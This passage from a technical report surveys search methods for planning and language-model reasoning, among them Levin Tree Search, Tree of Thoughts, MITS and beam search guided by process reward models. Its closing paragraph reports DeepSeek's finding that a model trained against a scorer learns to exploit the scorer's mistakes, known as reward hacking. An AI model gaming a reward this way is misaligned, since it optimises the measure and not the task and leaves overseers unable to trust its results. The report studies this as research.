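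The proposal therefore accounts for far more of the performance than the search does, but each figure reflects more than one change. The 1.4 points reflect both the loss of the search and a wider choice of stops, because the version without search could choose from the whole list and the full program only from its 32 draws. The uniform version changed the priors as well as the draws, though this probably matters less because, after the correction, the full program's priors are close to the shares of the draws anyway. Tao and Wang also used 32 draws throughout. A uniform proposal has only a 2.8 per cent chance of including any particular stop in 32 draws, so a larger sample might have recovered some of the loss.

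They then varied the search budget:

| Simulated transitions per decision | Gain in survival over no search, in points | 95 per cent interval | Transitions at least two steps deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.08 | −0.72 to 0.84 | 21% |
| 64 | 0.44 | −0.12 to 1.00 | 56% |
| 128 | 1.28 | 0.24 to 2.16 | 78% |
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.20 to 1.76 | 89% |
| 512 | 1.36 | 0.56 to 2.16 | 94% |
| 1,024 | 1.44 | 0.24 to 2.60 | 97% |
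| 2,048 | 1.40 | 0.44 to 2.32 | 99% |

With 32 transitions, the program can try each candidate about once, with no measurable benefit. The benefit appears at 128, when most of the work goes into checking what happens after the first stop. Larger budgets brought no further improvement detectable in ten scenarios. Here a larger budget only lets the program examine the same 32 draws more thoroughly, whereas in AlphaZero it also brings in neglected options. The best draws are often about equally good. The program picked the same first stop with 1,024 transitions as with 2,048 in only six of the ten scenarios, yet survival was practically the same.

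For the main test, Tao and Wang fixed the methods and the rules for interpreting the results before generating 30 new scenarios, and ran each method once. The strongest competitor was a scheduler from their earlier work, which combines hand-written rules with a small table of values that it learns during each run. The search program kept 45.45 per cent of the sensors alive and the scheduler 44.80 per cent. The average difference of 0.66 points has a confidence interval from −0.37 to 1.84, so it is unclear from this test which is better. A few large gains pulled the average up, and the search program did worse than the scheduler in 16 of the 30 scenarios. It also needed about 42 seconds of computing per decision, against 35 milliseconds for the scheduler. The search program beat a simpler rule that serves the sensors closest to failure, by 5.0 points and in every scenario.

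These results show that the learned proposal was much better than a random one, but we can't tell from them how many excellent stops it missed, because the program's searching versions all chose their candidates either with that proposal or at random.

### What uniform smoothing guarantees

Tao and Wang's program has a safeguard against a proposal that overlooks something. It mixes 5 per cent of a uniform distribution into the draws:

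β(a) = 0.95 · π(a) + 0.05 / M

where *M* is the number of stops on the list. Every stop, however low the policy rates it, then has some chance of entering the candidate set. With 1,125 stops, that chance is at least 0.05 / 1,125, or about 0.000044, on each draw. Over 32 draws it comes to

1 − (1 − 0.000044)³² ≈ 0.0014

A stop that the policy rates near zero therefore has about a 0.14 per cent chance of being a candidate at any one decision. Even if the stop remained available and worthwhile throughout a run of about 74 decisions, the chance that the program would consider it at least once is only about one in ten (slightly more if the list shrinks as sensors die). In the largest field Tao and Wang used, with 2,813 stops, the chance per decision falls to 0.06 per cent. More smoothing would help little. Uniform draws would raise the chance for 1,125 stops only to 2.8 per cent, and the version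 that used them lost 8.8 points.

A stop with a very low policy probability may wait a long time for its first visit even after it enters the candidate set. The smoothing applies to the draws but not to the policy's probability in the corrected prior, so the correction largely undoes it. For example, if the policy gives a stop a probability of one in a million and it happens to be drawn, its corrected prior is about 0.0007, compared with about 0.03 for an ordinary stop drawn once. Sampled MuZero avoids this problem in training by adding its random noise to the policy's probabilities as well as to the proposal distribution, so an action drawn because of the noise also has a usable prior.

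Training is also unlikely to teach the network to value a good stop that it has so far neglected. After learning from a hand-written planner, the network trained on the results of its own searches. For each decision, the training targets were the search's visit shares for the sampled stops, and zero for 224 stops picked uniformly from the list of 1,125. Any given stop has about a one in five chance of being picked as a negative example, but a neglected stop has only a 0.14 per cent chance of being a candidate in the search. It is therefore roughly 140 times as likely to be given a target of zero as to be searched. Training on its own searches produced no measurable change in survival (−0.12 points, with an interval from −1.08 to 0.96).

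The network can still learn to score such a stop highly. It scores stops by features such as the number of sensors in range and the energy they lack, so success at one stop raises the scores of similar ones. Two stops a few metres apart also charge nearly the same sensors, so missing the best one matters little if a neighbour is in the set. The same is probably true of a robot's joints, where a slightly different angle usually does almost as well, and this may be why three draws were enough for the humanoid. It is not true of a chess position with a single saving move, because no similar move would work in its place.

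This is a reason not to apply the 8.8 and 1.4 point figures to other domains. They come from ten simulated scenarios with one vehicle, one charging radius and one model of energy use. Tao and Wang suggest trying the approach in routing, scheduling and tool selection by AI agents, but tested none of these. The smoothing calculation does carry over, because it depends only on the number of draws, the share of smoothing and the length of the list. But smoothing needs a list of actions to spread the 5 per cent over. A language model writing a proof has no such list, and random strings of words would almost never contain a sensible step.

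## How do language models propose and order reasoning steps?

Since 2023, researchers have built programs that prompt a language model for several possible next reasoning steps, store them in a tree, and select which to continue. The programs differ in how they obtain and order the steps, which affects how much a person can check afterwards.

### Tree of Thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic design. A *thought* is a piece of text that serves as one step towards a solution. It might be a word in a crossword, an equation in an arithmetic puzzle, or a plan for a short essay. It should be short enough for the model to produce several good alternatives, and long enough to judge whether it helps. A single *token*, the word or part of a word that a model produces in one step, is usually too short to judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still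 describes the method in much the same way, as a generator of thoughts, an evaluator and a search algorithm.

The program can *sample* candidates by sending the same request several times, so that each answer is independent of the others. This suits long thoughts, which rarely come out the same twice, but it wastes calls on short ones. If the model gives one equation a probability of 0.7, five independent samples will all be that equation about 17 per cent of the time. The program can instead ask for a *list* of different thoughts in a single answer. This avoids repetition, but the probability of each item then depends on the items before it. The third item's probability, for example, isn't the probability that the model would have suggested it without the first two.

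One of the test tasks was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. The program asked GPT-4 for a list of possible next equations and had it rate each result three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It kept the best five and repeated the process. This solved 74 of 100 fairly hard puzzles, and keeping only the best result each time solved 45. An ordinary chain of thought succeeded 4 per cent of the time, and about 60 per cent of the chains had failed after their first equation. Even with 100 chains per puzzle, GPT-4 found no correct answer to 51 of the puzzles.

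Yao and colleagues argue that the method makes a model's decisions easier to interpret because the steps are in readable language. The saved tree shows which equations GPT-4 listed and how it rated them, but not which ones it left out. In this game, a short program can find the omitted first steps, because four numbers form six pairs and each pair gives at most six results, so there are at most 36 steps to check. Nobody can check every possible essay plan in this way.

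For crosswords, the program also prompted GPT-4 to give a confidence level for each word it proposed, and used these levels to decide which word to try first. It abandoned a partly filled grid whenever GPT-4 judged a remaining clue impossible. Some of these judgements were wrong. For example, GPT-4 treated "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". The program solved 4 of 20 crosswords with this pruning. Without it, the program reached the correct solution to four, including three that it couldn't solve within 100 steps when pruning. However, it submitted only one of the four correct solutions, because its rule for choosing a final grid picked the wrong grid for the other three. The confidence levels and judgements are easy to read, but they are the model's own reports and can be wrong.

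Rating each thought also takes extra model calls. Later systems often use a process reward model trained to do the rating, but that is still another model to run. The probability that a language model already assigns to any text it writes can guide the search with less computation.

### Levin Tree Search

LevinTS, the 2018 algorithm with a strict limit on its expansions, turns such probabilities into an order of search. It always takes the waiting state with the lowest

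cost = depth / path probability

The depth is the number of steps from the start, and the path probability is the product of the policy's probabilities for those steps.

A search that orders states by path probability alone can miss a nearby goal. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* gives an example with two branches, each with a probability of 0.5. The first never ends and has only one action at each state, so its path probability stays at 0.5. The second has two equally likely actions at every state, so a goal two steps from the start has a path probability of 0.25. A search that always takes the most probable state follows the first branch forever. LevinTS leaves the first branch by the fifth step, when the cost there reaches 10, because the goal has a cost of only 8.

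The limit on expansions is equal to the cost of the goal, which we can call *C*. The proof is short:

1. Cost never falls along a path, because depth rises and path probability cannot. Until the search reaches the goal, either the goal or a state on the way to it is waiting, at a cost of *C* or less. The search takes the cheapest waiting state, so everything it takes costs at most *C*.
2. Now consider the tree of all the states taken so far, including the goal. Each tip of this tree has a depth of at most *C* times its path probability.
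3. Every state except the start lies on the path to at least one tip. The number of these states is therefore no greater than the sum of the tips' depths, which is at most *C* times the sum of their path probabilities.
4. No tip lies beyond another, so their path probabilities add up to at most 1. This leaves at most *C* states besides the start. The search expands the start but not the goal, so the number of expansions is also at most *C*.

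If a solution takes four steps and the policy gives each right step a probability of 0.9, the path probability is about 0.656, and the search needs at most 4 / 0.656, or about 6, expansions. If one of the steps has a probability of 0.01 instead, the limit rises to about 549, wherever that step falls in the solution. If two steps have a probability of 0.01, the limit is about 49,000.

Making one step ten times less probable raises the limit on expansions tenfold, whereas in AlphaZero's formula a prior ten times smaller made the wait for a first visit nearly a hundred times longer. The number of expansions can be well below the limit. In a tree with two equally likely actions at every state, the limit for a goal ten steps down is 10,240, but the tree has only 2,047 states to that depth. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) adds that pruning, such as dropping repeated states, can also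 leave the limit far above the number of expansions needed.

The 2018 experiments show how much a few low probabilities can lengthen a search. A policy network trained on Sokoban solved about 65 per cent of levels when it played a single sequence of moves. With LevinTS, it solved all 1,000 test levels, using about 2.7 million expansions on 998 of them and about 3.9 million on the other two. Mixing 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into the policy gave each of the four moves a probability of at least 0.0025. This cut the total from 6.6 million expansions to 5.0 million, although the easier levels took longer.

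### The language model as policy

Pendurkar and Sharon (2026) applied LevinTS to language models in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*. Their program samples up to three thoughts from each state it expands and removes duplicates. A thought's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which the model already calculates, so the search doesn't need extra calls to the model to rate thoughts. The program doesn't ask the model for a list of thoughts, because a thought's probability would then depend on the items listed before it.

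It also doesn't rescale the sampled thoughts' probabilities to sum to one. If it did, three thoughts with equally low probabilities would each get a probability of one third, and could rank above a high-probability step elsewhere in the tree.

Pendurkar and Sharon compared LevinTS with guided depth-first search, which follows the best-looking branch to its end before trying another. They used three tasks: moving blocks into a given arrangement (Blocksworld), logical deduction in three to five steps (PrOntoQA), and sorting five numbers by swapping pairs. They chose small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, because they aimed to work with little computing power. They left out the Game of 24 because more than 40 per cent of the smallest model's proposed steps were invalid.

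The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with LevinTS first and depth-first search second.

| Task | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen 2, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2 steps | 8.9 / 8.9 | 15.5 / 11.1 | 33.3 / 20.0 | 31.1 / 26.7 |
| Blocksworld, 4 steps | 2.4 / 2.4 | 14.3 / 9.5 | 28.6 / 19.0 | 11.9 / 10.7 |
| Blocksworld, 8 steps | 0 / 0 | 1.3 / 0 | 10.6 / 4.6 | 2.6 / 2.6 |
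| Sorting | 5 / 2 | 20 / 15 | 47 / 47 | 26 / 22 |
| PrOntoQA | 18.6 / 15.6 | 27.8 / 18.8 | 70.4 / 49.0 | 21.6 / 12.8 |

LevinTS never did worse than depth-first search in these tests, though some of the differences are small. In sorting, for example, the smallest model scored 5 out of 100 with LevinTS and 2 with depth-first search. Sorting is the fairest test of the ordering rule because both searches used only the model's probabilities, while in the other tasks depth-first search also used the model's yes-or-no judgement of each step. The gains in sorting were modest, but the task needs few steps, so a better order can't help much.

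For these results, the budget was large enough for depth-first search to reach a final answer on every problem. Pendurkar and Sharon also varied the budget for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, counting each thought once when the model generated it and again if the model rated it. On two-step Blocksworld problems, accuracy stopped rising at a budget of about 15 thoughts. On four-step problems, depth-first search did slightly better at a budget of 15 because it reaches an answer sooner. LevinTS generally did better at other budgets. A beam search that kept the best three states at each depth did about as well as LevinTS on the two-step problems and worse on harder ones.

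The order also depends on a temperature setting, which adjusts the probabilities before the program uses them to rank branches. A temperature below 1 increases the differences between likely and unlikely tokens, and one above 1 reduces them. On four-step Blocksworld problems, a temperature of 0.01 made LevinTS behave much like depth-first search, and it solved 4.5 per cent of problems within 5 seconds and about 8.5 per cent within 20. At temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, it solved fewer problems within 5 seconds (3.5 to 3.8 per cent) but more within 20 (10.5 to 12 per cent). At 2.0, the search spread so widely that it solved only about 2.1 per cent within 20 seconds.

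The four-step example shows what temperature does to the limit. If each step is a choice between two single tokens, the limits are:

| Temperature | Every right step at 0.9 | One right step at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 4 | about 40,700 |
| 1 | about 6 | about 549 |
| 2 | about 13 | about 104 |

Pendurkar and Sharon prove that a higher temperature raises the limit on the number of thoughts when the model is "sufficiently accurate", meaning roughly that it favours the right token at every point. The middle column meets this condition, but the right-hand column does not, and its limit falls as the temperature rises. Nobody can tell in advance which case a new problem belongs to, and a recorded cost is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature used.

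### What the guarantee covers

LevinTS's guarantee covers less in a language model search than in Sokoban, where the algorithm can try every legal move and recognise a solved level. A language model search cannot try every possible reasoning step or recognise a correct answer.

First, the limit of 549 applies only to thoughts the program has sampled. A right step with a probability of 0.01 has about a 3 per cent chance of appearing in three samples. In the other 97 per cent of searches, the path isn't in the tree, so the limit doesn't cover it. A larger budget doesn't help, because the program never samples from a state again after expanding it. The actual chance may be below 3 per cent, because the program generates thoughts at a temperature of 0.8, which makes unlikely tokens rarer. Uniform mixing, as in Sokoban, isn't an option here. Pendurkar and Sharon add a tiny constant to the path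 probability, but only to avoid dividing by zero.

Second, the guarantee limits the number of expansions before the search reaches *any* final answer, right or wrong, and the program stops at the first one. In the example with the weak step, the model gives wrong alternatives to that step a combined probability of 0.99. If one of them leads to a wrong answer after four steps, with a path probability of 0.5, the limit for that answer is 4/0.5 = 8 expansions. The limit for the right answer is 549, so the search returns the wrong answer and never reaches the right one.

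Steps written in prose add a further difficulty, because the model assigns probability to an exact string of words and the same step can be worded in many ways. If a step has a total probability of 0.9, spread evenly over ten wordings, each wording has only 0.09. With four such steps, the limit for any one version of the solution rises from 6 to about 61,000. The order changes less if every branch loses probability in this way, but a step with one standard wording still has an advantage over an equally good step with many wordings. Blocksworld commands have a fixed form, so the experiments hardly test this problem.

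LevinTS leaves an unusually complete record of its search. Anyone with the saved probabilities can recalculate every cost, see why the search expanded one state before another, and find the step that delayed a solution. With access to the model, they can also measure the probability it would have given a step missing from the search. The probabilities don't show why the model rated a step as unlikely.

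### A trained controller

Li (2025), in *Policy Guided Tree Search for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, replaces the fixed ordering rule with a second network. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The language model still writes every step, one sentence at a time, but a small trained controller decides where in the tree it should write next. The controller has four kinds of action:

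- *expand*: continue from the current step
- *branch*: try an alternative to the current step
- *backtrack*: return to an earlier step and try an alternative there
- *terminate*: stop searching

Each backtracking distance is a separate action, so a tree with a maximum depth of 16 has 18 actions in all. Fixed rules block invalid actions, such as stopping before the model has reached an answer or the depth limit.

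The controller is a graph network, a network that takes a tree or other set of connected points as input. For each step in the tree, it receives the step's probability and the language model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that the model's last layer has calculated by the end of the step. Li trained the controller by reinforcement learning on up to 1,000 problems per task. The reward was based on the probability of the steps and the quality of the final result, with 0.1 subtracted for expanding, 0.2 for branching and 0.5 for backtracking.

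With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the controller raised accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems from 34.4 per cent with a plain chain of thought to 41.0 per cent. A Monte Carlo tree search reached 43.8 per cent, but generated about 16 times as many tokens as the plain chain, compared with about 5 times for the controller. Taking the majority answer of four separate chains scored 42.2 per cent with roughly four times the computation of one chain, so the controller had no clear advantage over voting on these problems. It did better on a set of algebra questions, scoring 60.6 per cent against 53.9 per cent for the vote. The controller did not beat a plain chain in three of the paper's 16 comparisons, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent.

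At every decision, the controller produces a probability for each action and an estimate of the total future reward, and the program can save both. A reader could learn from these, for example, that the controller gave backtracking three steps a probability of 0.7, but not which of the three steps had caused the problem or what was wrong with it, because that depends on how the network combined the hidden states. The penalties for the actions are readable too, but they only show what Li discouraged in general.

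When the step probabilities were removed from the controller's inputs, accuracy on the algebra questions fell from 60.6 to 50.8 per cent, slightly below a plain chain of thought. This is some evidence that the controller relies heavily on these probabilities overall, but it doesn't explain any particular decision. The language model writes the alternative steps, so if the controller chooses to branch and the model repeats the same mistake in new words, the search misses the right step even though the recorded action was sensible. Li acknowledges that the method doesn't address whether the written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning.

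### Scoring by mutual information

A high probability may only mean that a sentence is commonplace. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MITS*, score a line of reasoning by how much more probable it becomes when the model can see the question. The measure is *pointwise mutual information*:

score = log p(reasoning | question) − log p(reasoning)

The program calculates the score one step at a time. A language model, usually the one that generated the step, computes the step's probability twice, once given the question and the earlier steps, and once given only the earlier steps. The step's contribution to the score is the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities.

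One of the questions asks whether the ship that recovered Apollo 13 was named after a World War II battle. Suppose the model gives "The recovery ship was the USS Iwo Jima" a probability of 0.2 with the question and 0.0001 without it, for a score of about 7.6. A stock opening such as "Let us consider the facts" might have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, for a score of about 0.3. LevinTS would try the stock opening first because it is twice as probable given the question, while MITS would rank the sentence about the ship far higher.

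MITS normally samples about three next steps from each state, and adjusts the number according to how uncertain the model was at the previous step. At each depth, it keeps the 32 lines of reasoning with the highest average score per step. It uses the average because most steps score above zero, so a total would favour long answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, MITS answered 68.5 per cent correctly with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Tree of Thoughts scored 49.9 per cent with the same model, about the same as random guessing. MITS took 64 seconds per question, compared with 2.75 seconds for a majority vote among separate chains, which scored 56.1 per cent.

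Dropping the low-scoring lines saves computing time, but it is less clear that it improves accuracy. Li and colleagues also tested a version that kept every line, and it did better in seven of 12 comparisons.

Each sampled step has a score that can be inspected, as can the measure of uncertainty that sets the number of samples. A step that the model never sampled has neither, though someone who thought of it could calculate its score afterwards, as with LevinTS. By the rules of probability, the total score equals log p(question | reasoning) − log p(question), which measures how much the reasoning helps to predict the question, so a wrong answer that names the right ship and battle could score very well. The score also depends on the model that calculates it. On a set of science questions, replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter evaluator with a 7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy from 86.8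 to 90.6 per cent, with the same model generating the steps.

Li and colleagues' program multiplies the score of each line of reasoning by the share of the top-scoring lines that reach the same answer, then chooses the line with the highest result. On StrategyQA, this method was right 68.9 per cent of the time using the 16 best lines, compared with 63.3 per cent for the top-scoring line alone. Because the chosen line may not have had the highest original score, anyone tracing the answer needs the scores and answers of all the lines compared.

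## What goes wrong when a learned scorer prunes the branches?

At each depth, MITS permanently drops all but the 32 highest-scoring lines of reasoning, so it relies on its scores more heavily than LevinTS, which only postpones the steps it ranks low. Many systems train a network to produce these scores. Pruning with such a network can remove so many workable branches that the search finds fewer right answers than the language model would by starting each attempt from scratch.

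### Beam search and its scorers

*Beam search* extends several partial solutions in parallel. In the step-level version, the language model writes *K* candidate first steps, a scorer rates them, and the program keeps the *b* with the highest scores, the *beam*. The model then writes *K/b* continuations of each one it kept, which makes *K* candidates again. This repeats until all *b* solutions have reached an answer. With *K* at 64 and *b* at 8, the program drops 56 candidates at every step.

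An *outcome value model* is a scorer that estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. To train one, researchers have a language model write many solutions to problems with known answers, and a program labels each solution 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so nobody has to judge the individual steps. Training penalises the squared difference between score and label. If 30 of 100 solutions with the same opening succeed, the score that minimises the penalty for that opening is 0.3.

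A process reward model rates the correctness of each step, so it needs a label for each step, and people are slow to write these. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a common shortcut, in which a language model finishes the solution from each step, often several times, and a program labels the step by whether these *rollouts* reach the known answer. These labels record whether a step can lead to the right answer, so a process reward model trained on them is closer to an outcome value model than its name suggests. Because rollouts take a lot of computing time, Jiang and colleagues used outcome labels for their own tree search, and found that the scorer could also judge single steps to some extent.

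### Falling behind repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested both kinds of scorer on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems from Level 1 to Level 5. They built their generators and scorers from two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes each solution independently from beginning to end. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right.

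The table gives the lead of beam search over repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points of coverage, with DeepSeekMath.

| Scorer | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
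| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

The search led repeated sampling at every difficulty level with one finished solution, but trailed it at every level with 32. It trailed by the most on harder problems, the ones search is supposed to help with. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the search guided by the outcome value model at only four solutions. On GSM8K, the search guided by the process reward model lost its lead of more than 20 points by 16 solutions. Increasing the number of candidates while keeping eight at each step did not help, and sometimes reduced coverage.

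These comparisons count only finished solutions, not the candidates that the search wrote and dropped. The search wrote eight candidates for each one it kept, so finishing one solution took roughly as much text as eight independent attempts. Its early lead therefore came with about eight times as much text as repeated sampling wrote. At 32 solutions, it still wrote about eight times as much but solved fewer problems.

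The outcome value model did worse on problems unlike those it had trained on. When Yu and colleagues trained it on Levels 1 to 4 and tested it on Level 5, its deficit at 32 solutions grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points. The process reward model's deficit hardly changed, at 39.1 points. The table doesn't compare the two scorers fairly, because they were paired with different generators and the process reward model was trained on a public dataset that Yu and colleagues found noisy, with some labels missing.

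Coverage is the right measure when something can check every finished solution, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. Without such a check, a user who needs a single answer must choose among the 32 solutions and may pick a wrong one, so repeated sampling's advantage could be smaller.

### Generation failures and selection failures

A search has a *generation failure* when the language model never writes a workable step, and a *selection failure* when it writes workable steps but the scorer drops all of them. Both give a wrong final answer, so telling them apart requires finding out where the dropped candidates would have led.

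Yu and colleagues used rollouts to separate generation failures from selection failures in searches where an outcome value model kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. The language model finished the solution from every candidate four times on GSM8K or 16 times on MATH, and they counted a candidate as workable if any attempt reached the right answer. A failed search was a generation failure if some step had no workable candidate, and a selection failure if a step had workable candidates but the scorer kept none of them. Selection accounted for 77 to 89 per cent of failures across the models and problem sets. They did not repeat the analysis with the process reward model.

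The rollouts can mislabel a candidate. An opening that leads to the right answer one time in 20 has a 44 per cent chance of failing 16 attempts in a row, and an 81 per cent chance of failing four. A wrong step can also lead to the right number by luck. The test depends on the language model that finishes the solutions, since a sound opening counts as unworkable if the model can't complete it. With 64 candidates, the model has many chances to write a workable step, so a search with fewer would probably have more generation failures.

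In a second test, Yu and colleagues compared the scorer with an ideal selector at the first step only, using up to 256 candidates. The ideal selector keeps a workable candidate whenever there is one. As the number of candidates grew, the ideal selector succeeded on more problems, while the scorer improved only slightly, levelled off or got worse.

Yu and colleagues also tried making the search depend less on the scorer. The program drew candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always keeping the top eight. At the highest temperature setting, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 11 per cent more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0, so the choice was almost random. Yet random drawing kept at least one workable candidate more often than keeping the top eight did, by 6.1 percentage points on MATH and by 11.2 on Level 5 problems when the scorer had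 trained only on the easier levels. They measured this at individual selection steps, so it doesn't show that a whole search run this way would solve more problems.

### Why bad prefixes win

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, model the score of a *prefix*, or partial solution, as its true value plus a systematic bias and random noise. A program that keeps the highest-scoring prefixes therefore favours those with large positive errors. The more dead ends there are among the candidates, the more likely one of them is to get a high score by chance. This is a form of *over-optimisation*, in which selecting ever more strictly by an imperfect measure stops improving what the measure is meant to capture.

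Suppose a perfect scorer would give the only workable prefix 0.8 and every dead end 0.4, and the real scorer adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. In a direct comparison, the workable prefix usually wins, but its chances fall quickly as dead ends are added:

| Dead ends competing with one workable prefix | Chance that a dead end gets the top score |
|---|---|
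| 1 | 8% |
| 7 | 29% |
| 63 | 62% |
| 255 | 78% |

With 63 dead ends, the highest-scoring one gets about 0.87 on average, which is higher than the workable prefix should score. Keeping eight prefixes instead of one reduces the risk, because eight dead ends must then outscore the workable prefix to remove it, which happens about 21 per cent of the time. But the risk recurs at every step. If the search has a 10 per cent chance of losing its last workable prefix at each of ten steps, it keeps one to the end only 35 per cent of the time.

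A scorer can't easily make up for a weak generator. A weak generator writes fewer workable prefixes and more dead ends, so the same amount of noise does more damage.

Independent noise doesn't explain all of Yu and colleagues' results, though. If the scorer's errors were independent, a larger candidate set should help. In the example, 256 candidates from the same generator would contain about four workable prefixes, compared with one among 64, and a workable prefix would get the top score 60 per cent of the time, up from 38 per cent. An almost random choice also could not beat the scorer if its errors were independent, because a higher score would always be some evidence in a prefix's favour. The real scorers probably make the same mistake about many similar prefixes. If one candidate in 64 is a kind of wrong step that the scorer badly overrates, about 63 per cent of sets of 64 will contain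 such a step, as will 98 per cent of sets of 256.

### Keeping prefixes that differ

Joo and Klabjan's remedy is aimed at these shared mistakes. Their program, *maximin search*, chooses the set of prefixes with the highest

total score − B · √(sum of similarities)

It uses the scorer's internal activations to rate the similarity of two prefixes from 0 to 1. The sum includes each prefix's similarity to itself, which is 1, and counts each pair of different prefixes twice. *B* is how large the scorer's shared errors might be.

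Suppose the program can keep two prefixes. Two near-copies score 0.90 and 0.88, and an unrelated prefix scores 0.80. An ordinary beam search keeps the two near-copies. With *B* at 0.3, maximin search gives that pair a score of 1.78 − 0.3 · √4 = 1.18. The first copy and the unrelated prefix together score 1.70 − 0.3 · √2 = 1.28, so maximin search keeps them instead. If the scorer has overrated the copies, the search still has another line to follow.

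Joo and Klabjan prove that the penalty equals the largest total error the chosen set could have, provided that similar prefixes have similar errors and *B* is large enough to bound those errors. The program can't check either condition while it searches. It estimates *B* from how much the step scores vary within each solution, which Joo and Klabjan call a heuristic. The remedy also depends on how similarity is measured. On 100 MATH problems, maximin search solved 79 per cent, ordinary beam search 76 per cent, and maximin search with a different distance measure 74 per cent. The penalty would also miss an error shared by two prefixes that look unrelated in the scorer's activations.

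The main tests used two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, with a process reward model of 1.5 billion parameters. On GSM8K and MATH, the method's accuracy ranged from 0.2 points below ordinary beam search to 4.4 points above it. The paper claims average improvements of 17 to 35 per cent, but the accuracies in its main table give averages between 3 and 28 per cent for the four combinations of generator and search budget. The largest relative gains come from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. In one case, accuracy there rose from 8.9 to 16.7 per cent, or from fewer than three solved problems to five. The method added about 0.3 per cent to the running time and needed no retraining.

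A process reward model can give a high score to a step that is correct but brings the solution no closer, and diversity doesn't fix this. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, give the example of restating the problem. Their program multiplies each step's correctness score by a second network's estimate of the chance of success. A restatement might get 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, and a useful but less certain step 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. In the basic version, the program accepts a step with a probability equal to this product and otherwise samples another. After five rejections, it picks one of the five at random, with better odds for higher products. It writes several solutions this way and takes the majority answer. Fadeeva and colleagues report higher average accuracy than beam search and their other baselines.

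### Stronger scorers

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) used a stronger pair of models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and the process reward model released for it. Across 23 sets of problems, they compared several searches with *best-of-N*, which samples *N* complete solutions and returns the highest-scoring one. With eight solutions, best-of-N was right 72.7 per cent of the time, against 71.9 per cent for the best beam search and 71.2 per cent for a Monte Carlo tree search. These differences were not statistically significant, but the searches generated considerably more text than best-of-N.

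The scores were least reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search makes its first cuts using these weaker early scores, while best-of-N uses only the final ones. The Monte Carlo tree search also used only the scores of finished solutions, which may explain why it had the best average rank among the searches. Better scores for whole solutions would help best-of-N too, because at least one of eight sampled solutions was right in 79.8 per cent of cases, about seven points above best-of-N's accuracy.

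Scored search wins some comparisons. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) reports that a beam search keeping four partial solutions reached 51.8 per cent accuracy on MATH, compared with 42.4 per cent for best-of-N, with 64 scorer calls per problem. These figures are compatible with Yu and colleagues' result because they measure the accuracy of one chosen answer. For some problems, best-of-N's 64 complete solutions may have included a correct answer when the scorer picked a wrong one.

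Larger budgets can also help. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language model with a written marking guide scored partial answers to open-ended questions, and beam search improved with every increase in budget. But even at the largest budget, the search kept only five partial answers, far fewer than the 32 at which Yu and colleagues saw the biggest losses. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the search did worse than asking the model once, particularly with smaller budgets.

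In theory, pruning can save a lot of work if the ranking is good. A model that writes the right step half the time gets all ten steps of a solution right, on average, once in 1,024 attempts. A search that can recognise the right steps needs only a few tries at each. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove an advantage of this kind in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, for a beam search that ranks prefixes by the language model's own probabilities. Their proof requires the right prefix to be more probable than every rival of the same length. They also construct a problem that violates this condition, on which a search that keeps one prefix drops the right one at least three-quarters of the time, no matter how many samples it takes.

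### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search while developing its reasoning model R1, and abandoned both. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for dropping process reward models. It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be unreliable and people can't label enough steps by hand. Finally, a language model trained to get high scores from the scorer learns to exploit its mistakes, a problem known as *reward hacking*, and retraining the scorer to keep up takes more computing power.

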